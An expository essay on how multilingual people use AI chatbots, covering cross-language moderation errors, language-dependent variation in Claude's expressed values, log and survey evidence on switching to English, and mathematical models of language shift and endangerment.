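Social platforms use automated classifiers to find abusive posts. These classifiers sometimes remove harmless posts, which silences the people who wrote them, and sometimes miss abuse, which leaves its targets exposed. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) argue in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that both errors come from judging a message by its words instead of by what it does. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, a company that builds such systems.

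Classifiers can flag too many posts even in a language with plenty of data. Earlier research found that they labelled tweets in African American English as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. Moderation can also fail to stop harmful posts. An assessment commissioned by Facebook concluded that before 2018 the company had done too little to stop people from using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. Amnesty International reported that Meta's systems failed to detect content targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia. The company's choices about staffing and which posts to promote also mattered in such cases, so these cases don't show how much harm better classifiers would have prevented.

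Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages, using two sets of posts. The first set was harmless but resembled hate speech, such as a post quoting an insult to condemn it. The second was hateful but contained no slurs or swear words. The table shows results for three of the systems. The Hindi posts were in Latin letters, which is how many people type Hindi.

| Language | Keyword list: harmless flagged / hate missed | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged / hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged / hate missed |
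|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53% / 61% | 26% / 9% | 61% / 1% |
| Spanish | 37% / 63% | 31% / 9% | 64% / 4% |
| Arabic | 4% / 100% | 29% / 63% | 69% / 16% |
| Hindi (Latin letters) | 0% / 100% | 20% / 77% | 57% / 40% |

The keyword list flagged no harmless Hindi posts, but it also missed all the hateful ones. A platform that publishes only its wrongful removals could therefore make its worst-served language look like its best-served one. The larger guard models were much better than a small one at telling hateful posts from harmless ones in nine of the languages, but hardly any better in Arabic and Hindi, so the gap between languages widened.

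The posts were deliberately difficult, and developers built the guard models to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts. Sabadin and colleagues didn't test any platform's own system. They also didn't test their proposed remedy, classifiers that look for behaviour such as isolating or threatening someone, because suitable tests don't yet exist for harms like grooming and scams.

### When values vary by language

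The same model can also encourage people more in one language and criticise them more in another. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, examined 309,815 conversations about subjective questions in the 20 languages people use most on Claude.ai. Claude labelled which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, its own answers expressed. The researchers reduced these labels to four scales and adjusted for the task, the topic and the values users expressed.

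Claude's answers differed most between languages on the scale from warmth to rigour. Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic, where it used more polite language and praised people's ideas more. It expressed the most rigour in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. It was also most cautious in English and most deferential in Arabic. The four scales capture only 15% of the variation in the values Claude expressed, so it is hard to predict any one answer from the user's language.

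Anthropic doesn't know what causes the differences or how many of them are desirable. It gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of how good it is. Some variation is clearly reasonable, because conventions of politeness differ and a literal translation of a blunt English review could sound rude. Variation becomes a fault when it changes what the person learns. The Hindi answer can be warmer than the Russian one, but if only the Russian one points out that the plan has no money for rent, the Hindi speaker has received worse advice. The same applies to warnings about a medicine or a contract.

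The scales can't separate these cases, because an answer can score as warm whether or not it mentions the rent. Researchers could give Claude the same plan in both languages and have bilingual readers list the problems each answer mentions. They would also need to ask Hindi speakers how they want to hear criticism, since a model that treats them all as preferring praise would be stereotyping them.

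## Do people switch to English when they talk to AI?

Many multilingual people use English more with AI than in the rest of their lives. They may do so because AI works worse in their own languages, but that is much less certain. Early regular chatbot users were often students and professionals who already studied or worked in English, and they might have written in English even if chatbots had handled every language equally well.

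### Copilot conversations from around the world

The broadest evidence comes from Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) analysed 686,722 Copilot conversations from 54,841 users in 227 countries and territories between April and September 2024. They sampled up to 250 users per country and up to 20 conversations per user, and excluded anyone with fewer than five conversations to focus on repeat users. A language classifier labelled the conversations.

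For each country, Daepp and Slaughter compared the share of users who wrote mostly in English with the estimated share of the population that knows English. In Europe and the Americas, the share that knows English was generally higher, so many people who could have used English evidently didn't. In Africa, Asia and Oceania, the share of users who wrote mostly in English was higher.

They also compared models' average score in each language on MMLU-ProX, a translated exam, with how often people used that language. Languages that scored below about 65, even Arabic, were little used, generally less than a hundredth as much as English. Above 65, use was higher and mostly rose with the score. Average scores were 64.6 for the languages of Europe and the Americas, 58.1 for those of Asia and Oceania, and 41.3 for the five African languages. African languages were almost absent from the conversations.

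The figure of 65 is an average over 15 models, not a score for the model behind Copilot, so it shouldn't be read as the quality at which people start using their own language. The sampling probably shaped the curve too, because it included at most 250 users per country. If half the users in the sample wrote mostly in English, that would be about 27,000 people, over 100 times the maximum for a language spoken in only one country. Thai would therefore look rare even if every sampled user in Thailand wrote in Thai, while Spanish and French users could come from dozens of countries. But the limit can't explain the results for Arabic, which is an official language in more than 20 countries, or the near absence of African languages, since the sample could include up to 250 people from each African country.

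### Who the early users were

Daepp and Slaughter compared Copilot users with whole populations, but users may be much more likely to know English. Suppose that 20% of a country's people know English, but 80% of its Copilot users do. If 60% of users write mostly in English, English seems over-represented by a factor of three, even though a quarter of the users who know English chose another language.

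Many users were probably students. Schoolwork was the main use for most users in two thirds of the countries, and it was more common in poorer countries (its rank correlation with income per person was −0.64). In much of Africa and South Asia, universities and many secondary schools teach in English. A student in Lagos writing an essay in English would use English with Copilot even if it wrote perfect Yoruba.

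Chatbot users can differ greatly from the general population, as they do in India. According to OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026), people aged 18 to 24 send just under half of ChatGPT messages in India, compared with about a third worldwide. Indian users also ask about coding at nearly three times the median country's rate. OpenAI gives no figures on language, but young people who write software are likely to know English and to have learned technical terms in it.

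Awkward keyboards could also push people towards English. Estimates of how many people know English are noisy, and language classifiers make mistakes, especially on short messages.

The European results are harder to explain by who the users were. Early users in Europe were presumably also younger and better educated than average, and so more likely to know English, yet they used it less than the national estimates would suggest. Good models in European languages would explain this, as would most European schools teaching in the national language. Daepp and Slaughter say that their descriptive study can't establish what caused the pattern, and that models have improved in many languages since 2024.

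### Newer logs look less English

By June 2026, more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly wrote in a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic were the most common of these languages. Arabic's high rank is surprising given its tiny share of the Copilot sample, but the two companies have different users, and Daepp and Slaughter gave every country a similar weight.

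Among languages with at least a million active users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had the largest proportional increases in share since July 2023. These increases could have happened without anyone giving up English, because Uzbek's share also rises when a new ChatGPT user writes in Uzbek or an existing user switches to it from Russian.

Logs from research websites are a poor guide to which languages the general public uses with AI, because the results depend on who takes part. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* is a collection of conversations from a site where people, mostly AI enthusiasts, could try out many models. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) reports that 76.3% of a sample of 600 of these conversations were in English, while Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian had one each. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found that only 60.7% of the Australian conversations in another research collection were in English,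 with Persian, Chinese and Yoruba among the other languages. Australia has few Yoruba speakers, so a handful of heavy users may have skewed the figures. Even so, some people evidently keep using their own languages with a chatbot in a country where English dominates public life.

### What people report about their choices

*RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people find out whether they are talking to an AI, also asked participants for their primary language and the language they mainly use with AI. It recruited 784 people in five language groups through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

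| Group | Largest country of residence | Group's language is their primary language | Group's language is the one they use with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | South Africa (39%) | 76% | 96% |
| Spanish | Spain (61%) | 85% | 64% |
| French | France (51%) | 64% | 50% |
| Mandarin | Canada (30%) | 49% | 30% |
| Hindi | India (84%) | 86% | 13% |

Every group except English speakers used their language less with AI than in general, and the drop was by far the largest for Hindi. Poor performance in Hindi probably isn't the only reason, because leading models score nearly as well on exams in Hindi as in English. Most Indian universities and technology companies also work in English, and many Indians find it easier to type. The 151 Hindi speakers in the study weren't typical either, since 91% used AI every day and all of them used a British research website. A survey of farmers in Bihar could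 give a very different figure.

*Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) reports an Italian survey in which 95% of chatbot users wrote in Italian and 52% also used English. English was more common among graduates (56.5%) than among others (38.2%). Asked for their reasons, people often said they used English for work and Italian for personal matters, and some thought English gave more reliable results, especially for images. Another 26 people wrote almost only in Italian because they didn't know other languages well enough, and this kept them from using chatbots as they would have liked.

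Italian is one of the best-resourced languages, so people's beliefs about quality can affect which language they choose even where the real difference is small. The survey also shows that people who use English with AI often use their own language with it too, which a survey that records only one main language per person would miss.

### Habits that don't depend on chatbots

Many young people in Wales already write in English where they could use Welsh. The BBC's *Young people using English over Welsh on social media* describes a survey of about 1,600 young people there, a large majority of whom used mainly English on social media, even with other Welsh speakers. Messaging apps work as well in Welsh as in English, so weak language technology can't be the main reason.

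The overall result partly reflects who took part in the survey. The Welsh Language Commissioner's *The use of Welsh among children and young people* notes that over a third of the sample had gone to mainly English-medium schools and spoke very little Welsh. Young people who were fluent, had learned Welsh at home or had gone to Welsh-medium schools used it much more. The survey didn't cover chatbots, but a teenager who writes to Welsh-speaking friends in English will probably write to a chatbot in English too, however good the chatbot's Welsh is.

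China Daily quotes a similar worry from the Icelandic writer Ragnar Jónasson, who fears that Icelandic could be lost within a generation because children read in English, get their information from their phones and sometimes speak English to each other. His concern is the internet as a whole, and he gives no figures on chatbots.

### Four languages in Curaçao and Aruba

The studies so far relied on logs or on people's own accounts. Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bilingual*, watched what multilingual people did when they could use any language. They recruited 42 students in Curaçao and Aruba, two Caribbean islands in the Kingdom of the Netherlands where many people use Dutch, English, Spanish and a local creole every day. The creole, called Papiamentu in Curaçao and Papiamento in Aruba, has perhaps 250,000 to 350,000 speakers and little digital text. Still, it is the main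 home language of nearly 79% of people in Curaçao, compared with under 4% for English.

Each student had two five-minute typed conversations with a chatbot, first about university life and then about local food and traditions. The chatbot always opened in English. The researchers told students they could reply in any language and switch at any time. They instructed the chatbot to answer in the language of the student's latest message. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.5 in some sessions and Llama 4 Maverick in others.

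English was the most common language in both conversations. The table shows the average share of each student's messages in two pairs of languages.

| Students | Languages | University conversation | Culture conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 42 | Dutch and English | 78.1% | 67.4% |
| All 42 | Papiamentu/o and Spanish | 14.9% | 23.6% |
| 18 who used GPT-5.5 | Papiamentu/o and Spanish | 2.8% | 22.4% |
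| 24 who used Llama 4 | Papiamentu/o and Spanish | 23.9% | 24.5% |

The rise from 15% to 24% is weak evidence that people choose a language to suit the topic. It wasn't statistically significant for the whole group ($p = 0.08$), and nearly all of it came from the students who used GPT-5.5. The researchers didn't assign the models at random, so differences between the students may explain the contrast between the two groups. The university conversation also always came first. By the second one, students had seen how the chatbot responded and may have felt freer to try other languages, whatever the topic. A comparison group of 20 international students in Curaçao changed in the same direction, from 99% English to 87%, but they had the conversations in the same order. Future studies could separate the effects of topic and order by reversing the order for half the students.

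Two thirds of the students said they mainly use English with AI, although most used Papiamentu/o with family (74%) and friends (83%), and Dutch at university (60%). They apparently chose English for AI specifically, rather than using the language they studied in. Students who were more familiar with AI also switched languages less often during the conversations. Bush and colleagues suggest that these students may have learned from experience that English gets better results, and point to earlier research in which multilingual people avoided languages they didn't expect an assistant to handle. But the students who used AI most may also have been the most comfortable in English.

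The setting probably raised the share of English. The researchers recruited in university seminars, where English is one of the main teaching languages, and the chatbot greeted participants in English. Of the 64 people who began, 22 didn't finish, and they may have differed from those who did. The results are weak evidence of how a shopkeeper or a grandmother in Willemstad would talk to a chatbot, particularly by voice.

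Bush and colleagues expected students to feel less comfortable switching languages with a chatbot than with a person, but found no sign of this. When asked whether they were more comfortable switching with a chatbot, students gave an average answer of 2.93 on a scale where 3 is neutral. However, their answers to the reverse question were almost unrelated to these, when they should have been nearly opposite. The students may have understood the questions in different ways, so the result doesn't establish that they were equally comfortable with both. Comfort also doesn't determine which language someone will choose, since a student who is at ease writing Papiamentu to a chatbot may still write in English because she expects a better answer.

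### Which language the model answers in

A chatbot also affects a conversation through the language of its replies. Choosing that language is simple when someone writes in only one, but many multilingual people mix languages. *OLA* (2026) gives the example of a user who pastes in an English passage and asks in Korean whether an AI wrote it. The user expects an answer in Korean, although most of the text is in English. Models often get such cases wrong, so Bush and colleagues gave their chatbot explicit instructions.

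*Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two small open models would answer in the language that suited the user. The study invented bilingual users of Korean and English, or of Chinese and English, with different levels of skill in their second language. Each model received a past conversation that revealed the user's skill, followed by a new question that mixed the two languages. If the user's second language was weaker, the model was supposed to answer mainly in their first language.

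The models mostly replied in whichever language supplied the grammar of the latest question, regardless of the past conversation. When questions had English grammar with some Korean words, LG's EXAONE gave Korean speakers with limited English a suitable answer only 19% of the time. When questions had Korean grammar, English speakers with limited Korean got one only 2% of the time, so EXAONE wasn't simply pushing everyone towards English. If larger chatbots do the same, someone who writes in English out of habit will keep getting English back, even when earlier messages show that another language would suit them better.

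The low scores partly reflect a debatable standard, since some people who ask in their second language want an answer in it. When 25 Korean–English bilinguals chose suitable answers for the invented users, about 71% of their choices met the standard, and 81% did when the user had limited skill in their second language.

Replies that mix languages can also cause problems. *Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs* (2025) describes experiments in which people did a map task with a chatbot that mixed Spanish and English. They generally enjoyed the task when the chatbot switched languages predictably. When it switched at random or produced unnatural phrases such as "la fork", they enjoyed the task less and did worse at it.

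Some services give people no choice but to switch to English. According to official guidance on AI in Wales, summarised in ProMo Cymru's *AI and the Welsh language*, a chatbot that starts in Welsh and then continues only in English is likely to break the country's Welsh language standards. Logs from such a chatbot would show Welsh speakers switching to English even if they would have preferred to continue in Welsh.

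### A before-and-after test

If poor quality makes people use English, they should use their own language more once a model improves in it. Daepp and Slaughter propose treating the release of better models as a natural experiment. A good version would follow people who already use a chatbot and know both English and another language, $L$. It would compare them with speakers of a similar language, $C$, in which the model didn't improve:

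$$\text{effect} = (s_L^{\text{after}} - s_L^{\text{before}}) - (s_C^{\text{after}} - s_C^{\text{before}})$$

where $s$ is the share of messages that people write in their own language. Suppose that Swahili speakers go from 20% to 32% after an update, while speakers of the comparison language go from 15% to 18%. The estimated effect is 12 minus 3, or 9 percentage points. The comparison removes changes that affected both groups, such as a new voice feature. Following the same people matters because a better model also attracts newcomers who know little English, and they would raise Swahili's share without anyone having changed languages.

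The closest existing evidence is the growth of AI use in Japan and South Korea, but those data show how many people use AI, not which language they use. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) also attributes South Korea's rise to government policy and popular consumer features as well as to models' improved Korean.

A company could get a clearer answer by giving the improved model to a random half of its Swahili-speaking users a few months before the rest. It could tell some of them about the improvement, because people who gave up on Swahili two years ago may never try it again on their own. It could also randomly vary the language of the chatbot's greeting, much as Bush and colleagues recommend. If people who know the model has improved still write in English, schooling, habit or keyboards probably matter more than the model's quality. Separating homework from personal messages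 would help show which.

Outside researchers can't run this test with OpenAI's public figures. *Signals individual data* (2026) breaks down ChatGPT use by country, age and topic, but not by language. OpenAI already classifies each user's main language for its own analysis, so it could publish monthly shares by language and country, leaving out small groups to protect privacy.

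## Could switching to English with AI lead communities to give up their languages?

Nobody has shown that AI has led a community to give up its language, and it would be too early to see it happen. Language shift takes two or three generations, and the first children born after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 have just turned four. The concern that AI will lead communities to give up their languages is a prediction, based on a chain of reasoning from measurements. Mathematical models and the record of earlier technologies give some idea of how likely that prediction is.

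### From a poor chatbot to the family table

| Step in the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AI works worse in a community's language than in a dominant one | Measured in up to about 200 languages, with large gaps in those with the least data |
| Bilingual people therefore use the dominant language with AI | Partly supported: logs and surveys show much English, but schooling, work and keyboards may explain a lot of it |
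| The community's language loses a domain of use | Inferred |
| People come to see the language as less useful | Inferred, though jobs had this effect in places such as Oberwart |
| Parents speak the dominant language to their children | Inferred: no study has linked this choice to AI |

Whether AI reduces the use of a language depends on which language people used for the same task before. If a Basque student used to search the web in Spanish and now asks a chatbot in Spanish, they use Basque no less than before. But a farmer who used to ask a neighbour in Quechua about a sick sheep, and now asks a chatbot in Spanish, uses Quechua less. Researchers have recorded which languages people use with chatbots, but not which conversations the chatbots replace.

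The weakest step in the argument is the one from adults' habits to children's first language. Oberwart was stably bilingual for centuries, with both languages passed on to children. Parents might switch to English at home if they thought a child needed it to get good help from AI at school or work. But they might instead keep speaking the family's language, reasoning that the child will pick up English from screens anyway and can learn the family's language only at home.

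### A model with a tipping point

The best-known mathematical model of language shift comes from Abrams and Strogatz (2003), in *Modelling the dynamics of language death*. They imagined a population in which everyone speaks exactly one of two languages, X or Y, and is equally likely to meet anyone else. A language attracts people through its number of speakers and its status, meaning the social and economic opportunities it offers. The share of people who speak X changes at the rate

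$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (1-x)\,c\,x^{a}s - x\,c\,(1-x)^{a}(1-s)$$

where $x$ is the share who speak X, $1-x$ is the share who speak Y, and $t$ is time. The status of X is $s$, between 0 and 1, and the status of Y is $1-s$. The constant $c$ sets the overall speed of switching, and $a$ sets how strongly the number of speakers matters. The first term counts people moving from Y to X, and the second counts people moving from X to Y.

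Abrams and Strogatz fitted the equation to records from 42 regions of Peru, Bolivia, Scotland, Wales, Ireland and Alsace-Lorraine. The value of $a$ averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.25. When $a$ is above 1, the two languages can't coexist for long. There is one share of speakers at which the two flows balance, and any departure from it grows. To find it, set $dx/dt$ to zero and divide both terms by $c\,x(1-x)$:

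$$s\,x^{a-1} = (1-s)(1-x)^{a-1}$$

$$\frac{x}{1-x} = \left(\frac{1-s}{s}\right)^{1/(a-1)}$$

If the languages have equal status, the right-hand side is 1 and the tipping point is 50%. If the status of X falls to 0.40, the right-hand side becomes $1.5^{1/0.31}$, or about 3.7, and the tipping point rises to 3.7/4.7, or about 79%. If 60% of the population spoke X, it would then slowly die out instead of slowly replacing the other language.

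The table shows the share of speakers that X needs to survive. The outer columns use values of $a$ one standard deviation below and above the average.

| Status of X | $a = 1.06$ | $a = 1.31$ | $a = 1.56$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.45 | 97% | 66% | 59% |
| 0.40 | 99.9% | 79% | 67% |
| 0.30 | over 99.9% | 94% | 82% |

The 79% is therefore much less precise than it looks. The tipping point is also irrelevant to most minority languages, because a language with lower status and under half the population is already below it. In the model, such a language dies out with or without AI, so AI could only change the speed. For a language that 20% of people speak, lowering its status from 0.40 to 0.35 speeds up its initial decline by about a quarter.

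Nobody knows whether a bad chatbot would lower a language's status by 0.05, by 0.001 or not at all. Abrams and Strogatz chose the value of $s$ that made the curve match each language's past decline, rather than measuring status directly, and got values between 0.26 and 0.46 in their published examples. Some of their records were also indirect. They reconstructed part of Quechua's history from the share of Catholic masses offered in it. A good fit doesn't show that the model has the right mechanism, since *Language extinction and linguistic fronts* presents a different model that fits the same records as well or better.

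Abrams and Strogatz acknowledged that bilingual societies exist, contrary to their result. They suggested that in most of these societies, speakers of the two languages had lived apart and only recently begun to mix. They also pointed to Quebec, where laws, schooling and advertising slowed the decline of French. When they let a society raise a language's status in response to its decline, both languages could last in their equation.

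### What changes when people speak both languages

This model assumes that everyone speaks only one language, so it can't represent a woman who asks a chatbot for help in English and then talks to her daughter in Welsh. That is a serious flaw for judging AI's effects, because the concern is about bilingual people. *Modeling the life and death of competing languages* (2017), a review of the field, describes how quickly researchers challenged the result with more realistic equations. One early revision, in *Interlinguistic similarity and language death dynamics*, added a measure of how similar the two languages are, from 0 (no conversation is possible) to 1 (they are the same language). The fitted value for Galician and Spanish was 0.80, and languages that similar could coexist in the revised model.

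Louf, Sánchez and Ramasco (2021), in *Capturing the diversity of multilingual societies*, wanted a model that could explain places like Catalonia, where nearly everyone who speaks Catalan also speaks Spanish and the language has nevertheless lasted. In their version, adults can learn a second language but don't forget their first. A language loses speakers when bilingual parents pass on only the other one. If A is the dominant language and B the weaker one, the chance in each time step that a bilingual person is succeeded by a child who speaks only A is

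$$P(AB \to A) = \mu\, s\,(p_A + q\,p_{AB})$$

where $\mu$ is the death rate, $s$ is now the prestige of A, $p_A$ is the share of people who speak only A, and $p_{AB}$ is the share who speak both. The new element is $q$, the preference of bilingual people for speaking A. A similar expression gives the chance that someone who speaks only A learns B, which rises when bilinguals favour B.

In one of their examples, language A has more prestige (0.57) but bilinguals slightly prefer language B ($q = 0.45$), and B survives in a small bilingual community. Solving the equations for nearby values of $q$, with everything else the same, shows how much the outcome depends on that preference.

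| Bilinguals' preference for B ($1-q$) | Share of people who speak B in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 59% |
| 0.55 | 11% |
| 0.50 | 0% |

So the later models are less reassuring than "coexistence is possible" suggests, because in them a language's survival depends on the habits of bilingual people, which AI might change. But $q$ describes how bilinguals speak to everyone around them, so an hour of English with a chatbot affects it only if the habit spreads to conversations with people. Louf and colleagues also chose the values in this example to illustrate the model, not to describe a real community.

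Bilingual people's habits can limit how much a language is spoken, even when it has strong official support. Uriarte and Sperlich (2021), in *A behavioural model of minority language shift*, report that the share of people who speak Basque in the Basque-speaking regions rose from 22.3% in 1993 to 28.4% in 2016, largely because of schools. Over the same period, the share of people whom surveyors heard speaking it in the street rose only from 11.8% to 12.6%, and it had been falling since 2006. They explain this as a game between strangers. A Basque speaker who opens in Basque may have to switch awkwardly if the other person doesn't understand, so many open in Spanish, and two Basque speakers can end up speaking Spanish to each other. A chatbot with poor Basque would pose the same risk, while one with good Basque would remove it, at least in conversations with the chatbot.

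In the newest work, *Bayesian parametric estimation shows the effects of social prestige and bilingualism*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) try to measure these effects and their uncertainty. They fitted models with and without bilinguals to six cases, including Welsh, Scottish Gaelic and Catalan. In five of the six, the estimated rate at which people moved from speaking only the minority language to speaking only the majority one was lower when the model included bilinguals. For Gaelic in Sutherland, it was 0.011 with bilinguals and 0.150 without them. Part of that difference results from the model's structure, because people who become bilingual along the way no longer count as moving directly. For both Welsh and Gaelic, the evidence that English had higher prestige was also surprisingly weak, favouring unequal over equal prestige by a factor of less than three. If a century of records provides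 such weak evidence of the prestige of English in Wales, researchers will struggle to detect a small change in prestige caused by chatbots.

### How many people a language lets someone reach

The Dutch sociologist Abram de Swaan's hierarchy of the world's languages offers a way to define a language's usefulness without fitting it to past decline. In *Words of the World* (2001), he classes about 98% of languages as "peripheral", and less than a tenth of humanity uses them. Above them are about a hundred central languages, mostly national ones, then a dozen supercentral languages such as Arabic and Spanish, with English at the top. People mostly learn languages higher in the hierarchy than their own, so a Quechua speaker is far more likely to learn Spanish than the reverse.

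De Swaan's measure of a language's communication value is

$$Q_i = \frac{P_i}{N} \times \frac{C_i}{M}$$

where $P_i$ is the number of people who speak language $i$, $N$ is the whole population, $C_i$ is the number of multilingual people who speak $i$, and $M$ is the number of all multilingual people. Imagine a district of 100 people. Fifty speak only the national language, 20 speak it and a local language, 20 speak it and English, and ten speak only the local language. The national language scores $0.9 \times 1 = 0.90$, the local one $0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.15$, and English $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.10$. The ten people who speak only the local language have much more reason to learn the national language than English.

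Each person who learns a widely used language makes it more valuable to everyone else, so de Swaan thinks people can "stampede" towards another language and abandon their own. Once those ten people have learned the national language, knowing the local language no longer lets anyone reach additional people. The measure doesn't count other reasons to keep it, such as family and identity.

AI is hard to fit into this account because $Q$ counts only people. An assistant that works well only in large languages gives people another reason to know one of them, while good machine translation could reduce the need to learn English. But if everyone in a community already speaks the national language, they can already use AI in it, so better AI in that language gives them only a weak reason to stop speaking their own.

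### What schools, roads and screens have done

In *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity*, published shortly before chatbots spread, Bromham, Dinnage and colleagues (2021) compared 6,511 languages on 51 possible predictors of endangerment, allowing for the fact that related and neighbouring languages tend to resemble each other. Languages with fewer first-language speakers were more endangered, as were languages in countries where people spend more years at school and in areas with more roads. Years of schooling predicted endangerment much better than national income did.

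Contact with other languages did not appear to be harmful. Languages that bordered many others were less endangered on average, and languages on islands or in rough terrain were no safer. Bromham and colleagues suggest that roads matter because they bring commerce and central government to remote places and take people away to jobs in town. The findings on contact count against the simple argument that regular use of English with AI is enough to displace another language. To have a similar effect to schools and roads, AI would have to change which language people need to do well in life, as they seem to.

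These are correlations, and the best model explained only 34% of the variation in endangerment. The schooling figures are national averages, which may not describe a minority within a country. The predictors also don't include television, phones or internet access, so the study can't show whether digital technology has had a separate effect.

Bromham and colleagues also project that more than 1,500 languages will stop being spoken by 2100 unless communities and governments act. They took languages that fewer children, or none, were already learning and estimated how long the current speakers will live. The projection doesn't include any effect of AI, so the loss of 1,500 languages by 2100 wouldn't by itself be evidence that chatbots contributed.

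Iceland is a good place to study the effect of screens, because children there hear a lot of English even though few people in the country speak it as a first language. *Contact without Contact* (Sigurjónsdóttir, Nowenstein and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 724 children aged three to twelve in 2017 and 2018, mostly through their parents, and later tested 106 of them in person. English made up an average of 14% of the language the children heard or used on a typical day, ranging from zero to 52%. They averaged 90 minutes of English a day, most of it listening or reading, and more than eight and a half hours of Icelandic.

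Children with more exposure to English knew more English words, but the researchers found no effect of that exposure on Icelandic vocabulary. Parents who reported more English for their child also tended to report more Icelandic, so English wasn't simply replacing Icelandic. Children who used phones and tablets more had slightly smaller Icelandic vocabularies, whichever language they used on them. A large English vocabulary went with a smaller Icelandic one more often among older children, a possible sign that the languages compete more as children age.

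The study was part of MoLiCoDiLaCo, a larger project on digital contact with English. The project's *Final report, 2020* (2020) concludes that the status of Icelandic was still strong, but also describes changes in attitudes. Younger people felt less positive about Icelandic than older people did. Teenagers aged 13 to 16 associated English with entertainment and travel, and Icelandic with school assignments and "correct" usage. Children exposed to a lot of English also used the Icelandic subjunctive less.

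These results are evidence against the fear that English on screens quickly erodes a child's first language. They are less informative about smaller languages without state support. Icelandic is the language of Iceland's government, schools and most workplaces, so a child who watches English videos still needs it every day. A Quechua-speaking child may already hear Spanish at school, on television and in shops. The researchers also collected their data before chatbots, and most of the children's exposure to English was one-way. A voice assistant that talks with a child for an hour a day might have a larger effect, because children learn more from conversation than from listening.

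### Turning the argument into testable claims

Chang's paper on Hakka, a Chinese language spoken by a minority in Taiwan, breaks the argument about AI into eight propositions. Chang uses "grounding" to cover varied data, local knowledge, services that people can use for real tasks, and community control.

| | What Chang expects |
|---|---|
| P1 | The more unequal the data, the larger the gaps in AI performance between languages and varieties |
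| P2 | People who can and want to use a minority language switch away from it more often when AI performs worse in it |
| P3 | AI rewriting that favours dominant norms removes dialect and cultural features, even if the meaning stays the same |
| P4 | Less human writing and more reuse of AI text make later data less varied, unless people step in |
| P5 | Better-grounded data and models keep more of these features than equally accurate systems |
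| P6 | Communities with real authority over testing and correction find and fix more cultural errors |
| P7 | Grounding goes with more access, use and new content, within limits set by users' skills and institutions |
| P8 | Among services that increase use equally, communities rate those that keep variants and local control more highly |

P2 bears most directly on language shift. Chang limits it to people who start out willing to use the minority language, and researchers would have to account for their proficiency, the task and their earlier preferences. These conditions would exclude students who have to write in English for their courses. An experiment could give fluent Hakka speakers the same tasks with a better and a worse Hakka assistant, and count how often they switch to Mandarin. Chang adds that researchers would need to follow people over time, since enthusiasm for a new tool may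 not last.

None of the eight propositions concerns the language parents speak to their children, so all of them could be true without any change in what Hakka families speak at home. Chang doesn't claim otherwise, calls displacement through convenience a proposed mechanism, and says AI can't replace families in passing on a language.

Television may have contributed to the decline of Hakka in Taiwan, which offers one precedent for technology playing a part in language shift. Chang cites research based on national surveys from 2004, 2011 and 2016, which linked the loss of Hakka between generations to television, migration out of Hakka areas and marriage to people from other groups. But Taiwan's government restricted broadcasting in languages other than Mandarin for years, and the surveys can't easily separate the effect of television itself from the effect of that policy.

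### Why AI may add little

Long before chatbots, the linguist Salikoko Mufwene argued in *Colonization, Globalization, and the Future of Languages in the Twenty-First Century* that people blame global English too much for language loss. He holds that people shift to the language they need to make a living where they are. In Taiwan, the indigenous Formosan languages have lost ground to Chinese, the language of the island's economy, and English has played no part. Many African languages have lost speakers to other African languages that offered better economic prospects. English and other European languages replaced local ones mainly where Europeans settled in large numbers, as in North America and Australia. Elsewhere they often remained the languages of an elite, and most people had little occasion to use them.

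De Swaan's account of how languages spread supports the emphasis on institutions. He argues that for most of history they spread through migration, conquest, trade and religious conversion, and over the past century mainly through schools. De Swaan (2004), in *Endangered languages, sociolinguistics, and linguistic sentimentalism*, also objects to the phrase "language death", because languages lose speakers to more widely used languages rather than dying as animals do. Those speakers may gain from the move, but not every shift is a free choice, since many governments have punished children for speaking their own language at school.

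The speed at which AI is improving also supports the sceptics. In the most widely written African languages, the gap in AI quality has narrowed greatly within two years, while parents' choices about which language to pass on change over decades. A disadvantage that lasts five years is unlikely to change which language a generation speaks to its children. This argument is weaker for Quechua or Guarani, where progress has been much slower, and it doesn't apply to the thousands of languages in which AI barely works. But many speakers of those languages rarely or never use AI, so its quality can have little influence on them yet.

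Mufwene's argument is stronger against English as a cause of language shift than against AI in general. Chatbots now work very well in Mandarin, Hindi and Indonesian, the kind of languages people actually shift to. AI could also act through schooling and work, which already drive shift and which sceptics emphasise. For example, a school might give pupils an AI tutor that speaks only Spanish, or an employer might expect staff to work through an assistant that handles only Hindi. AI's share of the effect would be hard to measure separately and might still be small.

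Any effect would probably appear first in communities where many people use AI every day and where some parents pass on the language while others don't. A small change in how useful the language seems could sway some of those parents. Where no children are learning the language, families stopped passing it on before chatbots existed.

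## Could machine translation weaken English instead?

If translation becomes cheap and accurate, people can work, study and publish in their own language, so they have less reason to learn English. So far, the clearest measured effect is on English speakers in the United States, where employers have less need for people who know other languages. There is little sign yet that people elsewhere are learning less English.

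### The precedent of Latin

The best-known argument that machine translation could weaken English is in Nicholas Ostler's *The Last Lingua Franca* (2010). Ostler, a British linguist who chaired the Foundation for Endangered Languages, predicted that English would decline as the world's common language and that no other would replace it, because translation software would make a common language unnecessary.

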